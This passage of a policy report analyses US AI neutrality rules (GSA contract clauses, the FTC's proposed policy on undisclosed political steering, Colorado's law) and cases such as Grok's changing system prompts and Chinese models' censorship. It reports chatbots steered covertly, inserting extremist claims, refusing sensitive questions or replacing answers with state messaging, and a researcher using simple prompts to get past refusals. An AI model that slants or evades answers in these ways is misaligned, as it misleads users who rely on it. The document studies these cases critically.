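The ban on disadvantaging any viewpoint can conflict with the duty to be truthful. If an employee asks whether the 2020 election was stolen, an accurate answer disadvantages the view that it was. The clause doesn't establish which principle takes priority. A sensible official would put accuracy first, but a cautious contractor might prefer a chatbot that hedges.

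### The General Services Administration's three versions

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide purchasing contracts, had more trouble settling on a text. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March and required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems followed the two principles. The draft named DEI as a dogma and left out the exception for judgments that users can see. It also let the government test a system at any time with its own benchmarks, which it didn't have to disclose.

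The June revision made the neutrality requirements stricter but relaxed much of the rest of the clause. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) point out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that contractors would now have to "ensure" compliance, so they could no longer use a supplier's commercial practices to excuse a violation. The government would have to reveal its benchmarks only if it cited bias as grounds for acting against a contractor.

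GSA also dropped the reference to DEI and listed ways a slant might be introduced. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, the revised wording bans embedding ideological judgments through the choice of training data, fine-tuning, reference sources, system prompts or other settings. Researchers have used much the same methods to build politically aligned chatbots.

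GSA weakened its proposed clause after receiving more than 75 comments. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final clause omits the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and most mentions of the principles. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make their models prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity.

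| Text | Neutrality duty | Names DEI | Exception for slant that users can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No intentional ideological judgments | Yes | Yes |
| M-26-04, December 2025 | Same as the order | No | Yes |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | "Commercial efforts" to ensure neutrality | Yes | No |
| Energy Department, May 2026 | Ensure neutral default answers | No | Only if the user asks for a perspective |
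| GSA draft, June 2026 | Ensure neutrality | No | None in the wording that Venable quotes |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | No general duty; "reasonable efforts" at accuracy | No | Not needed |

The final clause still lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. A contractor could therefore lose business over a model's politics without breaking any clear promise about them. The clause still calls for documents on how contractors test for the "unbiased AI principles", although GSA cut the list of those principles (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

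The clause took effect on October 19, 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that it can apply before formal rulemaking. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of government-wide contracts on November 6, with formal rulemaking to follow.

There appears to be no public case of an agency ending a contract because a chatbot broke the neutrality principle. The rules are too new to infer much from this about how agencies will use them. A vendor that quietly changes its model after a complaint would also leave no public record.

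### Bills that would go further

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wants to extend neutrality rules beyond federal purchases. *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, from her office, says that the proposed TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would write the president's order into law and require regular bias evaluations of "high-risk" AI systems. The aim is to "protect conservatives and promote viewpoint diversity". *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, from Tech Policy Press, adds that independent auditors would look for discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation.

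Such an audit could test for discrimination against people or for bias towards a viewpoint. An auditor could check whether a lender's AI discriminates against Republicans by comparing its decisions on similar applicants. To check whether a chatbot argues more persuasively for gun control than against it, auditors would have to deal with the disagreements about how to measure neutrality. How much the bill would change for consumer chatbots depends on whether they count as high-risk.

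State legislatures are also considering AI bills, and FIRE, a free-speech group, objects to those that interfere with developers' design choices or force them to make disclosures. China regulates what consumer chatbots may say about politics, but it requires them to uphold official ideology rather than be neutral.

### Can a contractor know what the rule forbids?

Lawyers and contractors complained from the start that the terms were vague. In *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), Venable asked how the government would define "ideological dogmas" and "ideological judgments". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that ideological content could mean "very different things to different people". McSherry supports testing models for bias but wants rules that contractors and the public can understand.

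Contractors add that they often don't control the model, since many resell or build on another company's system. A trade group, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, said its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". The software company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, calling it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for everything that another company's model does (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

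Defenders can answer that the order already addresses much of this. It told the budget office to account for technical limitations and avoid "over-prescription", and it gives vendors a reasonable period to fix problems before they have to pay for a termination. Vought also tells agencies that resellers will have less information than developers. Contracts often use broad terms such as "reasonable efforts", which officials and courts interpret case by case.

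This reply works for the memo, which mostly requires vendors to hand over documents and correct mistakes. It works less well where a contractor must guarantee neutral answers and the government keeps its test secret. Grok's results varied widely from test to test, so a contractor could pass its own test in good faith and fail the government's. Publishing the test would largely solve that problem, though developers might then train their models to pass it. The government could reduce that risk by publishing its method and sample questions while keeping the other questions private.

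Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, responded to GSA's final clause with "Hallelujah". She told Will that the changes show how unworkable the neutrality requirement is "both technically and contractually". But the order still requires agencies to buy only models that comply with it, so GSA could soften the requirement but not remove it.

### An order that names the ideas it dislikes

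Critics also object that the order itself isn't neutral. It calls DEI one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies and defines it to include the use of concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism. It names no comparable ideas from the right. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had said the order was mainly aimed at DEI, according to Axios. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning".

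The definition could also work against the principle of truth-seeking. Suppose an analyst at a housing agency asks a chatbot why mortgage refusals differ by race. A good answer would cover income, credit history and the research on discrimination, some of which uses the term "systemic racism". A vendor worried about its contract might train the model to leave that research out. The analyst would then get a one-sided account, even if every sentence in it were true.

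Supporters can reply that DEI is only an example, since the order bans all partisan and ideological judgments. They can also point out that its definition of DEI includes suppressing facts about race or sex and discriminating by race or sex, which people of any party might oppose. Later texts give them some support, since M-26-04 restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", and GSA removed those words in June.

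The objection is therefore stronger against the order than against the contracts. It still applies to the contracts, because officials decide what counts as ideological, and their administration has said which ideology worries it most. A later administration could use the same general wording against conservative ideas. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will that an administration with a political agenda could read even the final GSA wording broadly, though the shorter text leaves less room for this than the drafts did.

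### Pressure on consumer products

The order formally applies only to government purchases, but it may also affect other users because developers commonly sell the same underlying model to agencies, businesses and the public. If a company changes its post-training to satisfy a federal buyer, ordinary users may get the changed model too, without a contract explaining why its answers changed. GSA's final clause makes this possible because it covers how contractors "design, train, and configure" a model.

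A vendor can limit the effect on its consumer chatbot by giving agencies a separate system prompt. This is cheap and would comply with the order, which allows vendors to take different approaches. But it wouldn't suit a company that fears public controversy over its consumer chatbot while bidding for federal work. Some supporters of neutrality rules would welcome an effect on consumer chatbots, which they also want to lean less to the left.

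The evidence for such pressure is only suggestive so far. OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias in the months after the order, and vendors can offer such results to agencies that ask for them. But both companies also want to keep customers from both parties, so the timing doesn't prove that the order prompted the tests. Comparing the federal and consumer versions of the same model, before and after a contract, would provide better evidence.

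## Treating undisclosed political steering as consumer deception

Federal purchasing rules don't apply to the chatbots that companies sell to the public. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising, argues that an existing consumer law covers some hidden political slant in these chatbots. In July 2026 it proposed a policy under which a company that secretly steers its chatbot towards an ideological goal is probably deceiving its customers. The company could keep the slant if it clearly told customers about it, so the policy is closer to a disclosure requirement than a neutrality requirement.

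The proposal carries out part of Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, to promote a single national AI policy in place of differing state laws. *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, says the order told the FTC to explain how federal consumer law overrides state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". The order's example was a Colorado law against discrimination by AI. The FTC (2026) approved the proposal 2–0 and took comments until July 31. A policy statement only tells companies how an agency plans to apply existing law. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), by the law firm BCLP, calls it "curious" that the FTC asked for comments on one.

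### How hidden steering becomes deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions.

The FTC begins by arguing that AI companies have promised in their advertising, explicitly or by implication, that their chatbots try to give the best answer they can. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) lists some of the FTC's evidence, including Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion".

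The FTC then argues that consumers reasonably rely on these promises. It cites a Forbes column about Anthropic's research, according to which more than 90% of users do no further fact-checking of AI answers. This is weak evidence about political expectations, because people also leave answers unchecked when little depends on them.

The FTC concludes that the promise becomes misleading if a company secretly gives its chatbot another goal. The FTC's main example is a developer that trains a model to correct what it sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. Such a goal matters to consumers because they may pay for a product that doesn't work as advertised, or act on answers that are worse by design. The company has then broken section 5, whatever its motive. *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Spencer Fane, adds that the FTC would not have to weigh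 the harm against any benefits, and that misleading even a small share of consumers can be enough.

Another of the FTC's examples is a chatbot that avoids politically sensitive topics without telling users. Refusing to take sides is one common definition of neutrality, so a company could build a chatbot that is neutral in this sense and still deceive its customers under the FTC's theory.

Critics mostly dispute the claim about what companies have promised. The International Center for Law & Economics examined the main AI providers' statements and concluded that the FTC may have no workable basis for enforcement. In a joint comment, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) point out that xAI advertises "unfiltered answers" while Anthropic advertises safety, so consumers have reason to know that chatbots are designed with different aims. Keith Fentonmiller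 complains in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) that the FTC didn't identify any false advertisement or deceived consumer. The legal theory could still be right, but without such examples the FTC has little evidence that the problem is common.

### Honest mistakes and adequate warnings

The FTC exempts errors that come from a model's technical limits, such as an invented court case, though a company could still break the law by overstating how rare they are. It does not object to blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks. It accepts that chatbots have to balance accuracy with other goals, such as brevity, and that users sometimes ask for fiction.

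A default lean is harder to classify. If it came from the training text and nobody intended it, it looks more like a technical limit than deliberate steering. But the FTC requires companies to have evidence for their claims. If a company's own tests reveal the lean and the company still advertises the chatbot as objective, the FTC could argue that the claim is unsupported, even though nobody steered the model.

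Companies can avoid liability through disclosure. A passage reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) requires them to make clear that they are "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested" or would expect. A line in the terms of service would not be enough, nor would a single notice that later advertising contradicts. The warning has to be more prominent and persistent the further a chatbot departs from what users expect.

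The FTC doesn't give approved wording for the warning. Arnold & Porter lists questions companies are likely to ask, including how often they must repeat the warning and who must give it when one business customizes another's model. A bank that adds its own instructions to a rented model, for instance, may not know everything the developer trained the model to do.

### Three invented chatbots

Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as conservative and puts the word in the product's name and above every conversation. Users who get conservative arguments about taxes are getting what they were promised, so the slant alone should not break section 5. The label wouldn't necessarily excuse false statements of fact. If the company also used a hidden system prompt to make the chatbot deny that vaccines work, the FTC could argue that "conservative" discloses a point of view but doesn't warn users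 about wrong medical answers. The case would be stronger if the company also advertised the chatbot as truthful.

A second company advertises its chatbot as objective but instructs it in the system prompt to favour one party's candidates. This is the clearest breach of the three, because the instruction contradicts an explicit claim that probably matters to people who use the chatbot to decide how to vote. Public Knowledge and the other two groups oppose the proposal but accept part of this reasoning. They write that ordinary deception law may cover a company that secretly builds a product to behave differently from how the company describes it.

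The system prompt would also be good evidence, since investigators could read the instruction without deciding which party is right. They might not be able to see the prompt from outside the company, but the FTC can order companies to provide information, as it did with seven chatbot companies in 2025 for an inquiry into child safety. Even if every fact the chatbot gave was true, that shouldn't be a complete defence, because the FTC's theory concerns the hidden goal, and a chatbot can favour a party just by choosing which true facts to mention.

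The third company trains its chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that the FTC thinks such training may break section 5. For example, a landlord might ask which of two applicants is more likely to pay the rent on time, and the training would stop the chatbot from using their ethnicity. If ethnicity helped predict late payment, the FTC could say that the company had put another goal ahead of accuracy. But landlords can't lawfully choose tenants by ethnicity, so a reasonable landlord might not expect the chatbot to use it.

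The answer might also depend on how the training affects accuracy. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the idea that correcting bias makes AI less accurate. It is right about some cases. A hiring tool that learned from managers who underrated women will underrate them too, and correcting this should improve its predictions. In other cases, forcing equal results for two groups could make predictions worse. The FTC doesn't give a test for telling these cases apart. Arnold & Porter is also unsure whether a general notice that answers comply with anti-discrimination law would protect a company.

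### The dispute with Colorado

Colorado's original AI law required companies to avoid outputs that could put some groups at a disadvantage, including through customers' foreseeable uses of those outputs. In April 2026, xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law itself forced developers to discriminate. On April 27, a federal court told Colorado's attorney general not to enforce the law while the case and the state's rulemaking continued.

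In May the Colorado legislature replaced its AI law with what Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) calls a lighter framework focused on disclosure, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The FTC objects that the new version "poses many of the same concerns", because a developer could still be liable for discrimination by its customers and might quietly distort its model's answers to avoid liability. In the FTC's view, obeying state law would not excuse the deception, and section 5 would preempt (override) the state law wherever the two conflict.

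Section 5 doesn't expressly override state laws, and states have their own consumer protection rules, so Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* concludes that the FTC would have to show a direct conflict. This requirement weakens the preemption argument, because the FTC itself says that disclosure can prevent deception. A developer that changed its model for Colorado could obey both laws by telling its users. The two would clearly conflict only if a state required a change and also stopped the developer from disclosing it.

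The FTC could reply that state pressure makes hidden distortion more likely, and that companies would struggle to explain every change to users. No court has ruled on this theory, and even if it is sound, a policy statement can't override a state law by itself. Public Knowledge and the other two groups cite a 2010 case in which a federal court threw out an order against the internet provider Comcast because the Federal Communications Commission had relied on a policy statement without enough authority from Congress.

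The dispute also has little to do with political answers. Colorado's new law covers tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care, and excludes systems that aren't meant for such uses. It normally wouldn't cover a chatbot that explains a ballot measure. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, says state AI laws apply in fields where it is already illegal for people to discriminate.

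### What supporters want

The strongest argument for the proposal is that it would let companies choose their chatbots' politics while stopping them from lying about that choice. Sayyed (2026) makes a limited version of this case in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, writing that people who rely on AI for important decisions "deserve to know" when its designers gave it goals that users wouldn't reasonably expect. But he thinks other parts of the proposal depart from the way the FTC usually analyses deception.

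The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, wants the FTC to go further. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), FDD calls the proposal "an important step" but complains that it overlooks foreign propaganda. FDD's research found that American models cite state-aligned media disproportionately often on international conflicts, partly because those outlets publish a great deal and don't charge readers. FDD wants companies to keep records of their main data sources and tell users when an answer relies heavily on outlets controlled by a hostile government.

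This would considerably extend the FTC's theory. A company whose model learned Russian propaganda from the web hasn't steered the model towards Russia's goals, so the error might be exempt as a technical limit. FDD instead treats the lack of information about sources as the deception. Its proposed label would at least be easier to write than a disclosure of ideology, because it would only have to name the source.

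Free-market groups, including the R Street Institute and the Cato Institute, also commented. Cato agrees with the FTC that state AI laws raise free-speech problems, but wants the agency to show restraint about its own powers.

### Whether a model has a neutral state

Some opponents, including the law firm ZwillGen in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), argue that the FTC misunderstands how developers build chatbots. Public Knowledge and the other two groups point out that a model becomes a useful assistant only through post-training, in which developers have to choose which answers to reward. There is no earlier, truthful version that developers could restore by removing the steering.

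They also argue that accuracy applies to individual claims and not to a model's behaviour as a whole. "The unemployment rate is 5%" can be right or wrong, but a request for the best arguments about immigration has no single correct answer.

This objection is strong against any rule that compares a chatbot with an unaltered original, but weaker against a rule that compares the chatbot with its advertising. A dealer who promises a red car can't deliver a blue one, even though cars have no natural colour. The FTC has a harder case because "best output" is a much vaguer promise than "red". The agency concedes that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw", and companies that can't locate it may avoid controversial subjects altogether.

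### Free speech and false advertising

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. Opponents of the proposal rely mainly on two Supreme Court cases. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California law restricting the sale of violent video games to minors. It held that games are protected speech even though they are interactive products sold for profit, because the basic principles of free speech don't change with each new medium.

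*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Texas and Florida laws that limited how social media platforms could moderate posts. The Court reasoned that platforms engage in expression when they select and arrange other people's posts, and that the government may not impose its own idea of "the right balance of private expression". The Future of Free Speech's *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), like Public Knowledge and the other two groups, applies the same reasoning to developers, who choose what a model learns and how it answers.

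If that is right, Congress could not simply require every consumer chatbot to be politically neutral. The makers of an openly conservative chatbot would have an especially good claim to protection because they clearly mean to express a view. Federal purchasing rules are easier to defend because the government can generally choose what it buys.

The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether a chatbot's answers have the same First Amendment protection as a video game or a curated feed. In a concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person is still making an expressive choice when a company leaves moderation to an AI model. The argument for protection is probably weaker when a chatbot's political slant is unintended than when the company chose it.

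False advertising is different because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims. A publisher may print a biography full of bad history, but it can't advertise the book as checked by three historians if nobody checked it. The government can punish that advertisement without deciding whether the history is right. Most of the FTC's earlier AI cases were about false advertising, including the one against DoNotPay for claiming that its chatbot could replace a lawyer.

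The FTC can use the same approach when it can point to a hidden instruction that contradicts a clear promise, as in the second invented case. Its case is weaker if it has to judge the answers themselves. To show that a developer distorted history to correct "historical injustices", the FTC would first have to decide which account of history was accurate. Public Knowledge and the other two groups compare this to an agency telling a newspaper to change its editing or print a warning because the newspaper promises the truth. A court might also treat a phrase like "truth-seeking" as a boast too vague to mislead anyone.

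Required warnings raise another free-speech problem. Courts generally let the government make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. A rule requiring companies to publish their system prompts might pass that test, since the text already exists. A company would have a better case against a rule requiring it to announce that it puts ideology before accuracy, especially if it denies doing so.

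Opponents also accuse the FTC of favouring one political side. The FTC's examples include "historical injustices" and "so-called 'equity'". The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), writing with eight other organizations, argues that the proposal comes from partisan priorities and not from the FTC's own findings. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* contrasts the FTC's rhetoric, which is aimed at progressive ideas, with its legal analysis, which covers misleading statements about any model. Defenders can reply that this analysis would apply equally to a chatbot secretly told to favour Republicans.

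The bigger worry is selective enforcement. Public Knowledge and the other two groups note that the FTC took no action against xAI after Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. They warn that a later commission could use the same theory against chatbots whose answers on climate or vaccines it disliked. Companies might change their products to avoid an investigation, and then no court would review the policy.

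### Since the comment period closed

The FTC does not appear to have finalized its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Holland & Knight (2026) still described the statement as proposed on August 19, and its official record still listed it as proposed at the end of that month. Spencer Fane had expected the FTC to finish it by autumn.

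There is also no sign of a case about political steering. The *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (October 13, 2026), a law firm's newsletter, covers FTC actions that month over car prices, martial arts franchises, hospital bills and contact lenses, but none over a chatbot's politics. The FTC could bring such a case without finalizing the statement, because section 5 already applies to AI companies.

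## The argument that claimed neutrality hides who shapes the answers

The FTC's theory applies to a company that secretly gives its chatbot a goal. Some critics object to the claim of neutrality itself. They argue that a company that calls its chatbot neutral draws attention away from the people who decide what goes into its answers. Their argument has four steps:

1. Every answer selects facts, sources and wording.
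2. The selection follows a standard that somebody chose.
3. People are less careful with a chatbot they believe to be neutral.
4. The configurer therefore gains influence that users don't see.

People on both the left and the right make this argument, usually about different companies. A blog post about Musk, *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’*, warns that whoever controls AI's training and responses "will control our prevailing narratives". Vice President JD Vance says the people building AI will push their politics into every answer. Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, replies that Vance seems to make an exception for Musk, the one person caught doing it. The FTC's proposal concerns companies that "surreptitiously" train models to produce "ideologically motivated distortions", a premise that Calvert (2026), in *Chilling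 Political Dissent*, calls speculative.

Researchers tend to worry about anyone who can shape a chatbot's answers. Andrew Hall writes in *AI’s Political Architecture* that executives are "effectively left to decide the ideological direction" of their models. He thinks this could lead to healthy competition between informed views or to a "billionaire-controlled media ecosystem". Kröger and Barkett warn that people who can steer a model's ideology could gain "disproportionate influence over public discourse".

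An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute makes the argument more generally. It criticizes scholars who hope that reasoned discussion, perhaps with AI's help, can replace the struggle between political factions. These scholars, it argues, imagine "that we can scrub power relations from democracy". The essay is about democratic institutions, not chatbots' answers, but the same criticism applies to anyone who presents a neutrality standard as purely technical.

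### How much of the argument holds up

A chatbot has to choose which facts to include in an answer. Suppose ten true facts bear on whether rent control works, five favourable and five unfavourable, and the chatbot has room for three. Of the 120 possible selections, none includes an equal number from each side, and 20 include facts from only one side. With room for four facts, 100 of the 210 possible selections include two from each side, but an equal count doesn't guarantee a fair answer, because some facts matter more than others. Shu and colleagues tested historical summaries that moved readers' opinions even though every version was accurate.

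Whether somebody chose the standard is less certain, because a default lean can come from the training text without anyone intending it. In Convovo's test of voting recommendations, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, according to Bot Mutiny. The ChatGPT app refused to name a candidate, and OpenAI says it designs ChatGPT to be objective by default. But Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, used simple prompts to get around the refusals in the ChatGPT and Grok apps. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the apps' choices largely matched those in the main test. Parikh thinks such leanings could also affect answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election.

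A refusal can therefore hide a lean, but a forced choice between candidates doesn't show how much that lean affects ordinary answers or whether OpenAI intended it. It is safer to weaken the claim that somebody chose the standard and argue only that OpenAI can find out about a lean in its model and decide whether to reduce it.

The evidence is thinnest on whether people are less careful with a chatbot they believe to be neutral. Communication researchers call the mental shortcut of assuming that machines are more objective than people the "machine heuristic". He and colleagues explained in a similar way why people followed the verdicts of slanted chatbots. But *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* (Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) notes that scholars still disagree about how people view news from algorithms compared with news from human journalists.

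People also seem to judge an AI's objectivity by whether it agrees with them. Messer (2025), in *How do people react to political bias in generative Artificial Intelligence?*, ran three experiments with 513 participants in total. People who thought the AI's text or images matched their own politics accepted the AI more readily and relied on it more. They were also more willing to give it access to sensitive functions on their phones and to support its use in loan approvals and social media moderation. Messer attributes this to people seeing AI as a social actor and taking political agreement as a sign of objectivity.

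If Messer is right, a left-leaning chatbot may seem neutral to a left-leaning user even without a "neutral" label, while a conservative may not believe the label. The hidden influence would then mostly reinforce what people already think. Harrison reports better ratings for models told to be neutral, but those ratings can't isolate the label's effect because the instruction also changes the answers. Researchers could test the label by showing everybody the same slanted answer, calling it neutral for a random half, and comparing how much each half's views changed.

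Egorov and Sonin's model gives a good theoretical reason to expect the label to matter. In the model, users who know about a chatbot's slant can correct for the predictable part of it, but users who believe the chatbot is neutral make no correction.

Real people don't seem to correct for slant this well. In the experiments by Fisher and colleagues, people who noticed the slant were not clearly less affected by it, and people who knew more about AI were only slightly less affected. This supports the claim that the people who configure chatbots have influence, but it also suggests that they don't need to hide it. The influence may be small in everyday use, since a chatbot that covertly promoted universal basic income for eight weeks had little effect on its users' politics.

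### Grok's changing instructions

Grok is the best-documented case of a company changing a chatbot's politics while promising neutrality. Musk describes Grok as "maximally truth-seeking" and committed to "political neutrality", according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok had an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI reversed the change and blamed it on a former OpenAI employee, according to Nolan's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025).

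On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. Grok stopped within a few hours, and many of the replies were deleted. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* says that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before blaming an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt. The company's statement didn't name the person responsible. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), it said that somebody had "circumvented" the review process for prompt changes. xAI promised more checks and, as IT-Online reports, began publishing Grok's system prompts.

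xAI made the next changes deliberately. In June a user complained about Grok's answer that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By July 6 its instructions allowed "politically incorrect" answers, and they also told it to assume that the media were biased. Fortune (2025) reports that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation. A few days later it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction, but restored it on July 15.

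The New York Times recreated earlier versions of Grok by running the model with the system prompts xAI had used on different dates. It then asked each version 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. The table includes two of the changes it found, as The Decoder describes them, and a third that WBUR (2025) reports.

| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
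|---|---|---|
| Has the left or the right been more violent since 2016? | Couldn't say "without neutral statistics" (May 16) | The left, by number of incidents (July 6 instructions) |
| How many genders are there? | "Potentially infinite" (July 8) | Two (July 11) |
| What is the greatest threat to Western civilization? | "Misinformation and disinformation" | "Low fertility rates", after Musk promised to "fix that by morning" |

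Grok's answers about violence show how much the choice of measure matters. Its June answer was about how deadly the violence was, and its July answer counted incidents. A user who saw only one answer would not learn that the other measure might support the opposite conclusion.

xAI had only partial control over the result. By July 11, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, mostly on the economy and government, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. These figures are from the Times, quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). Later changes brought Grok closer to neutrality again, according to Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*. The clearest evidence that the instructions mattered comes from a version for businesses that ran without them. Its answers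 to the same questions were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's posts when asked for its view on a controversial subject, such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. xAI explained that the model had no opinion of its own and so looked for what the company or Musk had said. The company changed the prompt to stop this. If that explanation is right, Musk's views influenced the answers even though nobody had told Grok to follow them.

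In 2026, tests still found that Grok differed politically from its main rivals. An audit in May put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favoured the left, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). That comparison covers only biased answers, and The Washington Post's test found that Grok 4.3 gave left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones.

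Convovo's October test suggests that much of Grok's lean now comes from the web results it retrieves. Without web access, Grok 4.7 refused to choose a candidate in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). Posts on X, which Musk also controls, appeared in the search results behind 41% of its answers. The researchers also found that some requests contained extra instructions, which they had not written and could not see. They don't know whether these instructions affected the recommendations, and Grok's maker, now called SpaceXAI, didn't respond to reporters in time.

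Grok is strong evidence that whoever configures a chatbot can change its political answers. It is weaker evidence that a promise of neutrality makes people less wary, because Musk complains about Grok's answers in public, and Republicans and Democrats already react differently to its name. A chatbot from a quieter company, with an owner whose politics are little known, would be a better test of that second claim.

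### Governments as configurers

China's rules for public chatbots require both objectivity and loyalty. Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that harms the nation's image. Article 7 requires them to improve the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data.

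*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia, describes how later technical standards turn these principles into a test. Before launching a chatbot, a provider must submit 2,000 test questions. The chatbot must either refuse or stay within approved limits on at least 90% of them, and may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. Providers also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords.

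In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the others refused at most 2.8%. Some answers were made up, such as one model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Another model, ChatGLM, refused questions with an apology that it could "only provide objective information", the kind of response that critics of claimed neutrality fear.

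Pan and Xu caution that they haven't proved regulation caused the differences. But the gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on less sensitive subjects, so weaker technology or different training text can't fully explain it. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before the 2023 rules took effect, and it refused to answer less often than the other Chinese models.

CEIAS found that official Chinese positions also appear in answers about other countries. It asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan. On sensitive topics, Kimi K2.5 replaced the answer with official Chinese messaging about a third of the time, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so about a quarter of the time. When asked how Australia views the international order, for instance, Kimi soon turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On the ten worst-affected topics, official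 messaging replaced 59% of answers in Mandarin and 24% in English. CEIAS asked each question only once in each language, used another AI to score the answers, and reached the models through a service whose versions may differ from the originals.

Most users would notice if an answer about Australia turned into praise for China, but it is harder to notice that a chatbot is neutral only on some topics. CEIAS describes an investigation by the China Media Project in which Alibaba's Qwen3 produced the rules it was apparently following. The rules included keeping answers about China "positive and constructive", while answers about the United States, Kenya or Belgium were to be "neutral and objective". A tester who asked only about other countries could conclude that Qwen3 was neutral.

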